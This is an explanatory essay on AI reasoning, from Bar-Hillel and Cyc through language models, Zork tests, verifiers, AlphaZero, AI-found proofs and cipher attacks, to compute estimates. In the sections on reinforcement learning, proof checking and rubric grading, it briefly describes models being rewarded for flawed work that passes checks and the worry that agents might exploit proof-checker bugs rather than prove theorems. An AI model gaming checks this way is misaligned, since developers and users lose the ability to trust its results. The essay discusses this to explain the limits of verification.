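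The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a program could determine the meaning of any word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text, and that Weaver was wrong to extend it to machines.

Very little of the difficulty is search. Bar-Hillel considered a Russian sentence of twenty words that might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. Suppose that existing methods settle all but four of the words, and that each of those four has three possible renderings:

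3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 renderings

Samuel's checkers program examined two or three thousand positions for each move, so a translation program could easily list 81 renderings. The hard part is scoring them. In checkers, a count of pieces roughly indicates who is winning, but nothing so simple shows which rendering is right. Bar-Hillel warned that people who saw the number of possible renderings fall from tens of thousands to about eighty believed most of the work was done, when the remainder would take many times as much effort.

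### A pronoun that changes its meaning

Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, gave a neater example in his doctoral thesis, quoted in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022): "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. The two sentences have the same grammar, so any purely grammatical rule picks the same group both times and is wrong once. A reader has to know that people refuse permits when they fear violence, and that a group that advocates violence gives others a reason to refuse it one.

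Researchers call such a pair a Winograd schema. The best-known one is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", where "small" can replace "large". The reasoning goes like this:

1. "It" could be the trophy or the suitcase.
2. An object fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside.
3. Making the object larger can therefore stop it from fitting, but making the container larger can't.
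4. So the thing that is too large is the trophy, and by the same argument the thing that is too small is the suitcase.

Once the program has the fact about containers, it has almost nothing left to work out. This supports the claim that reasoning over symbols needs little computation, but only after that fact has been picked out from everything else there is to know about trophies, suitcases and travel.

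### Why nobody can finish the list of facts

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone should simply give the machine the facts. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopaedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

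Bar-Hillel's chair example is a weak argument, because a program can derive all of those facts from a rule or two about numbers. Similarly, the rules of checkers fit on a page and generate about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give an example from biology. For the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, it would take around a hundred million statements to say separately that a moose is not a mouse, that a mouse is not an oak, and so on for every pair. One rule replaced them all: assume that two groups in the biologists' classification don't overlap unless one belongs to the other. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might make such inferences, but he objected that nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

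The stronger reason is that everyday rules have exceptions. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, lists typical pieces of common sense. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The rule about hearts fails during heart surgery, and the rule about noses fails in the dark. Exceptions also have exceptions: teachers mostly sit, gym teachers don't, and a gym teacher recovering from an injury does. Even the toy box could be inside a writing pen if the sentence came from a fairy tale, as Bar-Hillel noted. The rules of checkers are complete because they define the game, whereas rules about noses or boxes describe things that exist independently of them, so any list may miss a case.

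### Cyc, the attempt to write the facts down

Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, started the Cyc project in 1984 to write the facts down anyway. His reasons included Bar-Hillel's pen example and a version of Winograd's demonstrators example. He thought programs could not learn much by reading until they had enough common sense to understand the text, so people would have to supply the first million or so rules by hand. According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), the original plan was to encode, within ten years, 400 sample articles from a desk encyclopaedia and everything a reader must already know to understand them.

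Lenat's staff took random passages of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's knowledge. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the reader knows the wet head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. A staff member would write "horses have heads" in a formal logical language, then generalize it as far as it stayed normally true, for example to "animals have heads". Further rules stated that a thing with a head has only one, that two horses don't share a head, and that a horse keeps the same head all its life. Cyc treated nearly every rule as true by default and attached it to one or more contexts, so it could list several Jedi within *Star Wars* while treating none as existing in the real world.

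Lenat and Marcus show how such rules combine. Someone sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Cyc needs six rules:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
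- People smile when something makes them happy.

The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until, after about half a dozen steps, it reaches a contradiction. It can then list these steps as its explanation. The result is a good argument rather than a proof, because each rule has exceptions.

By 1995 Cyc had about a million hand-written rules, which had taken 100 person-years of work. By 2023 it had tens of millions, and the project had taken 2,000 person-years. In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Liu puts the cost at $200 million.

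With so many rules, search became a problem again. Cyc could derive tens of billions of new conclusions from its existing knowledge in a single step, and trillions of trillions in a few more. Its general theorem prover could in principle work on any question, but Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it as a last resort and run out of time, and that this had been happening for decades. His team switched the prover off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

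Cyc depended instead on more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners. One answered questions about chains of relations, such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. It worked out all the chains in advance and stored the results, so it could answer in one step, much as Chinook looked up the endings of checkers games in a database. Another balanced chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the team showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often wrote a new reasoner based on their answer.

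With these shortcuts, Cyc running on an ordinary laptop could work out almost instantly how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. This is evidence that common-sense inference can take little computation, provided that people have already written the facts and the shortcuts. Cyc is an extreme case of the trade-off Moravec described in 1976, in which programmers spend more time on the design so that the machine has less to do.

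### What Cyc could do, and why it stayed narrow

Cyc did some useful work. An early prototype checked personnel records for violations of common sense, such as employees hired before they were born. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found many statistical links between mutations and diseases, most of them probably accidental, and Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. One chain had about ten steps, leading from a mutation to a protein to a disturbance in bone. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the database. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for wider use.

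Cyc did not become the general system Lenat had planned. In 1995 he wrote that it was close to being able to start learning from text. Almost thirty years later his staff were still checking every rule by hand. He and Marcus acknowledged in 2023 that Cyc was often too slow, that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, and that it understood ordinary language much less well than ChatGPT. Davis, a computer scientist who has worked on common-sense reasoning for decades, reported in 2016 that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". Researchers who needed a source of general knowledge turned to Wikipedia or to simpler databases. Davis also thought that keeping a system like Cyc from being distracted by the wrong rules was probably harder than giving it enough of the right ones.

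*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, a 2025 paper that favours explicit reasoning, suggests that Cyc had little influence possibly because it was a closed system. Davis noted that newcomers found Cyc hard to use and that the company had published astonishingly few examples of what it could do. He added that its customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had paid the bills for thirty years. Lenat and Marcus argued that Cyc, unlike language models, kept a complete record of where each conclusion came from, and they proposed combining the two. In his obituary of Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus wrote that what Lenat had tried to do "still must be done".

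Secrecy can explain why outsiders ignored Cyc, but not why Lenat's own company, which had full access, never got the system to extend itself by reading. The obstacle seems to have been that every new subject needed more rules, and often new shortcuts, that only skilled people could write, which was the problem Lenat had set out to overcome.

### How a language model stores what it has learned

A language model acquires facts through training, not from people entering them by hand. Its parameters start as random numbers. A program feeds the model a piece of text, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The program then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats the process on more text. The models that solved Winograd schemas in the early 2020s had up to about a hundred billion parameters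 and had trained on around half a trillion words.

A model can predict the next word better if its parameters reflect how the world works. After "the trophy won't go into the suitcase because the suitcase is too", the word "small" is much more likely than "large", and the same relation between size and fitting applies in many sentences about cars and garages or feet and shoes. Training favors adjustments that improve predictions across all these sentences over adjustments that help with only one, so the parameters come to reflect something like the general relation. No single parameter contains it, and nobody can look it up like a rule in Cyc.

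Lenat and Marcus doubted that text was a sufficient source of knowledge, because people don't write down what everyone knows. They searched for whether people believe that cats can breathe and found millions of pages about related matters but none that answered the question. But Cyc's own method of finding rules weakens this objection, because its staff found facts about horses' heads in sentences whose writers had taken those facts for granted. Training exposes a model to sentences like these billions of times and adjusts its parameters when they lead to a poor prediction.

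After training, the same parameters can also score possible readings, which Bar-Hillel's 81 renderings had no way to do. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test, in which the tester puts each candidate into the sentence in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the words after it. This ranks the candidates in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. Here is the trophy sentence with invented probabilities.

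| Reading | "is" | "too" | "large" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| because the trophy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| because the suitcase | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The tester takes the trophy as the model's answer. The procedure works like a checkers program that scores the position after each legal move and looks no further ahead. The search is very small, with two candidates and one evaluation of each.

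The evaluation is where the computation goes. Samuel's formula took 7.5 milliseconds on the IBM 704, or about 300 instructions. The two versions of the trophy sentence come to about 30 tokens, and a model with seven billion parameters does roughly two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × 7,000,000,000 operations × 30 tokens = 420,000,000,000 operations

That is more than a billion times as much arithmetic as Samuel's program did to score a position. In the ordinary design, the network uses every parameter to process every token, including parameters that have nothing to do with luggage. A system that fetched only the relevant facts from outside the network might need far less arithmetic.

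A model's size limits how much it can store. Seven billion parameters of 16 bits each take up 14 gigabytes, while thirty million Cyc rules, at a generous 100 characters each, would take up 3 gigabytes. So even a small language model has room for more than Cyc, but this doesn't tell us how many facts it contains, because the same parameters also handle spelling, grammar, style and everything else that helps with prediction. Test scores give a rough idea of how much size matters. Gevers and colleagues tested models on WinoGrande, a collection of problems similar to Winograd schemas, on which guessing gives 50% and people score 94%. Llama 2 scored 69% with 7 billion parameters, 72% with 13 billion and 78% with 70 billion. However, the largest of three Gemma 2 models scored below the smallest. Earlier research that Gevers and colleagues cite found that larger models memorise more of their training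 text, and that models of any size best memorise text that appears often.

### What happened to the Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 that Winograd schemas should serve as a test of machine intelligence. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, could write only about three an hour. In 2016 six programs entered the only competition, which used 60 ambiguous pronouns from books and other published texts. Most relied on hand-written knowledge, and their programmers had included only what the published examples needed. On new examples these programs did no better than guessing. The winner, a neural network, got 58% right.

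Then, in May 2019, a language model with some extra training reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 schemas, and by November another had passed 90%. People score about 95%.

Levesque and Davis had expected only a program with common sense to pass. Davis, Kocijan and colleagues later judged that the test had failed to measure common sense. In 37 of the 273 sentences, simple word associations gave away the answer. For example, people talk about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. Many schemas had also appeared on web pages, and one large collection of training text contained 58% of them. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that researchers had been wrong to assume that machines must solve a problem the way people do. The same assumption makes a program's skill at checkers look like general intelligence.

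Gevers and colleagues found that memorisation had little effect on models' scores on WinoGrande, whose test answers are private. But when they reworded the sentences so that the missing word came at the end, Llama 2's scores fell from 69% to 58% for the smallest model and from 78% to 70% for the largest. A person who knew why trophies don't fit into suitcases would hardly notice the change. The drop shows how fragile such knowledge can be in a small network, but these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so we can't infer from it how reliable the knowledge is in a large one.

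### The test on Zork

Resolving pronouns tests whether a model can choose between two readings, while *Zork*, a text adventure from 1977, tests whether it can act on what it reads, hundreds of times in a row. The player explores an underground empire, collects treasures and puts them in a trophy case. Like checkers, the game has fixed rules and an exact score, but it never shows the player the complete state or a list of legal moves. It describes each place in a few English sentences, and the player types commands such as "open mailbox". The player has to work out that a dark room requires a lamp.

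Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, had versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini play the first game in the commercial *Zork* series. Each model played five times with a short prompt and five times with a long one based on the original manual. A run ended if the player died, the model gave up, or the game reached 500 moves. The maximum score is 350 points, which a player who knows the game can reach in 228 moves, according to the website Affine Layer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with about 75 points, and the average score was below 10% of the maximum. Neither the manual nor the models' extended "thinking" setting made a noticeable difference.

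ChatGPT went back several times to a mailbox that it had already emptied. Claude dropped its lantern to mark a path through a maze and later walked into a dark area without a light. Claude's parameters very likely reflected what a lantern is for, since it had been using one, but it failed to apply that knowledge when it chose what to drop. So the test is better evidence of trouble with keeping track of what has happened and thinking ahead than of missing facts.

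Gerrits had no human players for comparison and called the results a starting point for discussion. Aiken's *zork-bench* (2026) supplied a rough comparison two months later. Even with tools for taking notes and drawing maps, most models collected only a couple of treasures and found fewer than half the rooms in 500 turns. But people who had never played *Zork* did no better in an hour, and one run by Claude Sonnet beat them. An expert needs only a few minutes, so a low score in a first hour is weak evidence about general reasoning. Some models also benefited from memory, typing the solution to one puzzle as soon as they entered the room.

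Newer models have gone further, at least on a small scale. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a ten-room game, built in April 2026, in which the player must find three keys and work out how to turn a rotating room with a crank. That summer, Claude Opus 5 became the first model to finish it, running in software that the game's creator had written for the purpose. The game was new, so no old walkthrough could have helped. Progress is uneven, however. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* tests models on a card game with a long rulebook. Random play builds up 3.5 points of fatigue a round, which allows about five rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1 points, which allows nearly eight, but they remained far behind an expert and did not improve over 30 attempts.

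### Learning instead of small search

By late 2026 language models do a great deal of open-ended work that hand-built reasoning programs never managed, such as drafting reports, writing software from loosely worded requests, and carrying out long jobs across several programs. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%, according to results published by Snorkel AI. At these rates neither model is close to replacing a professional, and the test includes only tasks whose outcomes a tester can check. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* described Narayanan's view in January 2026 that expert-level reasoning in law or science was "very much unsolved", but by that autumn models were completing more than a third of such long tasks. Programs in the tradition of STRIPS or Cyc could not have started on most of them, because somebody would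 first have had to formalise each one.

The method that worked was learning on a very large scale. Researchers stopped trying to write the rules and the evaluation function by hand, and instead used a vast amount of computation to learn both from a vast amount of text. The models also search, in that they may write out pages of working and try several approaches before answering. But they mostly generate these approaches from their own parameters, so even the choice of what to try comes from stored knowledge.

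This history doesn't prove that general reasoning needs a lot of computation. Cyc was limited by a shortage of skilled labour rather than machine time, and its ability to answer questions at laptop speed suggests that using common sense may take little computation once a system has it in the right form. But nobody has shown how to get enough of it into that form with little computation. People tried to write it down for forty years and covered too little, and the networks that cover enough do billions of operations for every word they read.

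## How a program finds out whether its answer is right

Training a language model to predict the next token teaches it to continue a text as its writer would have, even where the writer was wrong. To solve a problem that nobody has solved, a system needs a way to check its answer without a known answer to compare it with.

A verifier is a procedure that reliably decides whether a proposed answer is right. For a sliding puzzle, a program can replay the moves to check a solution. A search needs a verifier to determine when to stop, and a system that learns from its own attempts needs one to determine which attempts to reward.

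Suppose a language model gets a certain problem right in one attempt out of a hundred. If it makes 500 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

Suppose a program generates 500 answers to a problem, of which about five on average are right. If it has a verifier, it can keep an answer that passes, so it nearly always solves the problem, at 500 times the computation of a single attempt. Without a verifier, it can't tell which answers are right. Taking a vote, as Meyerson and colleagues did for the Tower of Hanoi, helps only if the right answer is the most common one.

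A slightly unreliable verifier can be almost useless on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred. If one attempt in a hundred is right, out of 10,000 attempts it accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. If only one attempt in 10,000 is right, it accepts that one and about 100 wrong ones. The verifier therefore has to accept a smaller fraction of wrong answers as problems get harder.

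Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Complexity theorists define the class NP, roughly, as the problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a school timetable with no clashes.

### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

AlphaZero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. Its programmers gave it the rules but no human games, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability P for each legal move and a number v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. The network's parameters start as random numbers, so its first outputs are meaningless. The program then repeats four steps.

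1. It searches. Before each move, the program follows 800 lines of play. At every position along a line, it picks the move with the highest value of Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average prediction from earlier lines through that move, n is the number of those lines, N is the number of lines through the position, and c is a constant. The first part favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network considers likely and the search has neglected.
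2. It moves. The program usually plays one of the moves that the search tried most often.
3. It reads off the result. When the game ends, the rules give a number z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. It updates the network. The program adjusts the parameters to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log P, where π is the share of the search's lines that went through each move. This brings v closer to the actual result and the probabilities closer to the search's preferences.

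In an invented example, after 100 lines with c = 1, one move has Q = 0.20, P = 0.5 and n = 60, which gives 0.28. Another has Q = 0.15, P = 0.3 and n = 10, which gives 0.42, so the next line tries the second move. By the end of the search, 70% of the lines have gone through that move, and the player later wins the game. The update therefore raises the second move's probability above 30% and raises v for the position.

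The searches in the first games are nearly useless, because they rely on a random network. Reliable information comes only from the ends of games, where the rules decide the winner. The network learns from these results which positions just before the end are winning. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then use those predictions, and the network gradually learns to judge positions closer to the opening.

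Samuel had to set a fixed value for a piece by hand to keep his checkers program playing to win. AlphaZero did not need this, because it learned what counted as winning from the result of every game.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. Checking who had won took a negligible part of that computation, and no person had to judge the games. The trained program examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, and still played better than the version of Stockfish it faced. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that Go is so subtle that no scientist had found successful heuristics for it, so programs had to learn them. AlphaZero was stronger than the leading programs in chess, shogi and Go.

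### Narayanan's argument about feedback

Narayanan suggested that this kind of learning may explain why success at chess does not carry over to law. In chess, a program can play millions of games and learn the result of each one immediately and accurately. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argued in January 2026 that no program can write millions of legal arguments and get comparable feedback on which of them are good. A lawyer who spent an hour grading each of 44 million arguments, working 2,000 hours a year, would need 22,000 years.

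Narayanan suggested a different limit for medicine, that a program can't quickly become superhuman when it has only existing medical knowledge to work with. He introduced both ideas with "maybe", and concluded that the limits on human reasoning may also apply to AI.

The argument about law explains well why a program might not become superhuman at it. It explains less well why a program might not become as good as a lawyer, since lawyers don't learn from millions of verdicts either. The argument also depends on the feedback coming from legal work, but a model might learn to reason on problems that a program can check, then apply the same skills to law. Developers might also build a grader for legal arguments that is imperfect but good enough to learn from.

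### Training on problems with checkable answers

Developers had been training models on checkable problems for some time when Narayanan wrote. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned this way from mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests.

In a typical version, the model writes 16 attempts at the same problem, and a program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The training program then makes every token in the right attempts a little more probable and every token in the wrong ones a little less probable, in proportion to these differences.

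If all 16 attempts fail, every attempt gets exactly the average score and the model learns nothing from the problem. AlphaZero rarely had this difficulty, because its opponent was always about as strong as it was. Developers of language models have to find problems that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes solve.

The check also applies only to the final result of each attempt. A model gets full reward for a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number, and for a program that passes its tests but has a bug they don't cover. So even when answers can be checked, a model can learn something slightly different from what its developers wanted.

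### Mathematics, where a machine can check the proof

Once somebody has written a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it exactly, and nearly as easily as a game of chess. Searching for a proof is open-ended, though, because a mathematician can bring in any object from any field at any step, or invent a new one, while a chess player chooses among a few dozen legal moves.

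In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement could improve on it by much. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, and Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, n^1.014 is only about 1.2 times n, so counting pairs in examples was unlikely to settle the question.

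Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more pairs at distance one. Algebraic number theorists knew these systems well, but nobody had expected them to matter for this question in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. OpenAI did not say what the proof cost.

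In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. It showed that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents, which are copies of a model that work on a task with tools such as code and can exchange messages. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down, and it passed useful ideas from each group to the rest. The agents had a proof after 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens of output. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

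OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, worked out that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same price, the share for Navier–Stokes is:

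$15 million × 130 / 300 = $6.5 million

The internal model may have cost more or less to run than Astra, so this is only a rough figure.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written as 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function is zero, which give information about how prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

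Lean users confirmed within a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), described four checks:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two separate tools compared the two.
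- The proof is valid. Several independent checking programs accepted it, and two of them come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

The last check mattered more than it would have a few years earlier. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and people began to worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, had not seen any agent try this without being asked. But a verifier that catches human mistakes well enough may still fail against a system that makes billions of attempts to get past it.

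Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power he used (Grey Enlightenment, *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, 2026). He says that he suggested combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof therefore doesn't show what Claude would have done with only the statement of the hypothesis and a verifier.

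A proof checker also can't tell whether the formal question is the one people care about. The official Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force, and OpenAI's proof depends on one. According to Scientific American, the problem is solved as written but not as many experts imagine it. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* calls the force a controversial loophole. The monkey's goal Have(bananas) had the same weakness, since rotten bananas satisfied it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the proof it published in prose. So the Lean check confirms the theorem but not the written argument.

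### Attacks on ciphers

Cryptographers can often check an attack by running it. HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers had proposed it as a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding, developing and checking the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices.

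The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. Several copies of the model read the literature, worked on the mathematics and ran experiments. One dismissed the key idea, a hidden symmetry in the structure HAWK relies on, but another found a way to use it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. The attack also runs in a few hours against a weakened version that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge.

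The same model improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, also for about $100,000. Nobody can run this attack, because it requires the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The model found it in about a week, but people had to check it, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic reported that its researchers now spend the vast majority of their time on such checks.

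### Work that people have to judge

A program can't check most office work in either way, so developers have turned to approximate graders. In one method, a language model writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points, and a second model marks each answer against it. For a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit, the rubric might give two points for the amount, two for the date the tenancy ended, four for the correct legal deadline and one for politeness. A letter that gets everything right except the deadline scores five out of nine. Training then proceeds as with mathematics problems, using this score as the reward.

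Rubrics make it possible to grade millions of letters, which partly answers Narayanan's argument. But the model that writes the rubric may get the deadline wrong, and the model that grades the letters may accept a wrong deadline because it is stated confidently. Training also rewards whatever the grader mistakes for quality, so these mistakes can become more common as training continues.

Different ways of judging the same kind of work can also produce different rankings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives each model a rubric score and an Elo rating on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Elo ratings come from comparing competitors in pairs, as in chess. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest rubric score, 66.1%, but another model that scored 61.2% had a slightly higher Elo rating, 1,800 against 1,785. A developer who trained on rubric scores would be aiming at a somewhat different target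 from one who trained on pairwise comparisons.

In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), people judge AI agents' work on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and the judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Many failures were obvious, such as damaged files or unfinished work, and others were poor-quality work.

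In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while the other models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, even though no program can decide whether an architectural drawing is as good as a professional's. This is the strongest evidence that models can do professional work without exact feedback.

The rise doesn't show which kind of training caused it. Reasoning skills may have carried over from mathematics and programming, or developers may have used rubrics to reward similar projects. Part of the gain may also have come from things a program can check, such as whether a file opens or a video has the right length. AI companies seldom publish enough about their training to distinguish these explanations.

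Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects much wider effects, but he too refers to testing when he says, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test".

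In the freelance results, AI's skill on testable problems seems to carry over partly, but not completely, to other work. Claude Fable 5.2 did worse than the freelancer on 58.7% of the projects, some months after AI systems had begun solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The index compares each result with the work of one professional, so even a score of 100% would not show that a model was better than every professional, as AlphaZero was better than every human chess player. Narayanan's argument about feedback is most convincing for that superhuman level, and the freelance results don't test it.

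## How much computation the systems have used

Few developers publish how much computation they used to train a system, so other researchers have to estimate it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, from 2018, describes two methods. A researcher who knows the size of the network and the amount of training data can count the additions and multiplications. Otherwise, the researcher can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time, and the fraction of top speed the chips probably reached, which OpenAI usually took to be a third. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, counting gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and the chip method gave 5 × 10¹⁷.

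The two methods often agree this closely, though the chip method can easily be off by a factor of two. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, or ten for systems older than 2012. Many current figures come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch grades its estimates by confidence, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains. Nine times out of ten, the true figure should lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that such figures cover only the final training run. Developers often train a system several times to find good settings, and seldom report the earlier runs.

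### Why instructions and FLOP are only roughly comparable

The older systems' computation is counted in instructions and the newer ones' in FLOP. An instruction can add two numbers, but it can also copy or compare numbers or jump to another part of the program. One instruction on a modern chip can carry out dozens of FLOP. FLOP counts can also differ by a factor of two, because chips usually multiply and add in a single step, which Epoch counts as two FLOP and some researchers count as one. Epoch also doesn't adjust for precision, although a modern network often uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

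Deep Blue's computation is even harder to estimate. Moravec's figure of 3 million MIPS is the speed an ordinary computer would need to match it at chess. On any other task, the machine ran at about 1,000 MIPS. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine built for one job, so Deep Blue's circuits probably did much less work than a 3-million-MIPS computer would.

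Counting operations also leaves out the time chips spend fetching numbers from memory and sending them to other chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced an index that includes both in measuring chips' capacity to run models. For these reasons, a difference of less than about tenfold between an instruction count and a FLOP count means little.

### Two worked estimates

The rule of two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, gives a general formula:

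inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the ones the network uses for a given token. In many recent models they are only a fraction of the total, because the network is divided into blocks and sends each token through a few of them. The formula is most accurate for short texts, because relating each token to the text before it takes more computation as the text gets longer.

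A model with 100 billion active parameters that handles 10,000 tokens, most of them its own working, therefore uses:

2 × 100,000,000,000 × 10,000 = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

Deep Blue had about three minutes for each move. At 3 million MIPS, or 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, one move took:

3 × 10¹² × 180 = 5.4 × 10¹⁴ instructions

Hsu's higher estimate of the work per position would put one Deep Blue move at 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. One long answer from the language model takes about as much computation as one to four of Deep Blue's moves, and a 40-move game takes as much as ten or more long answers.

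### The systems side by side

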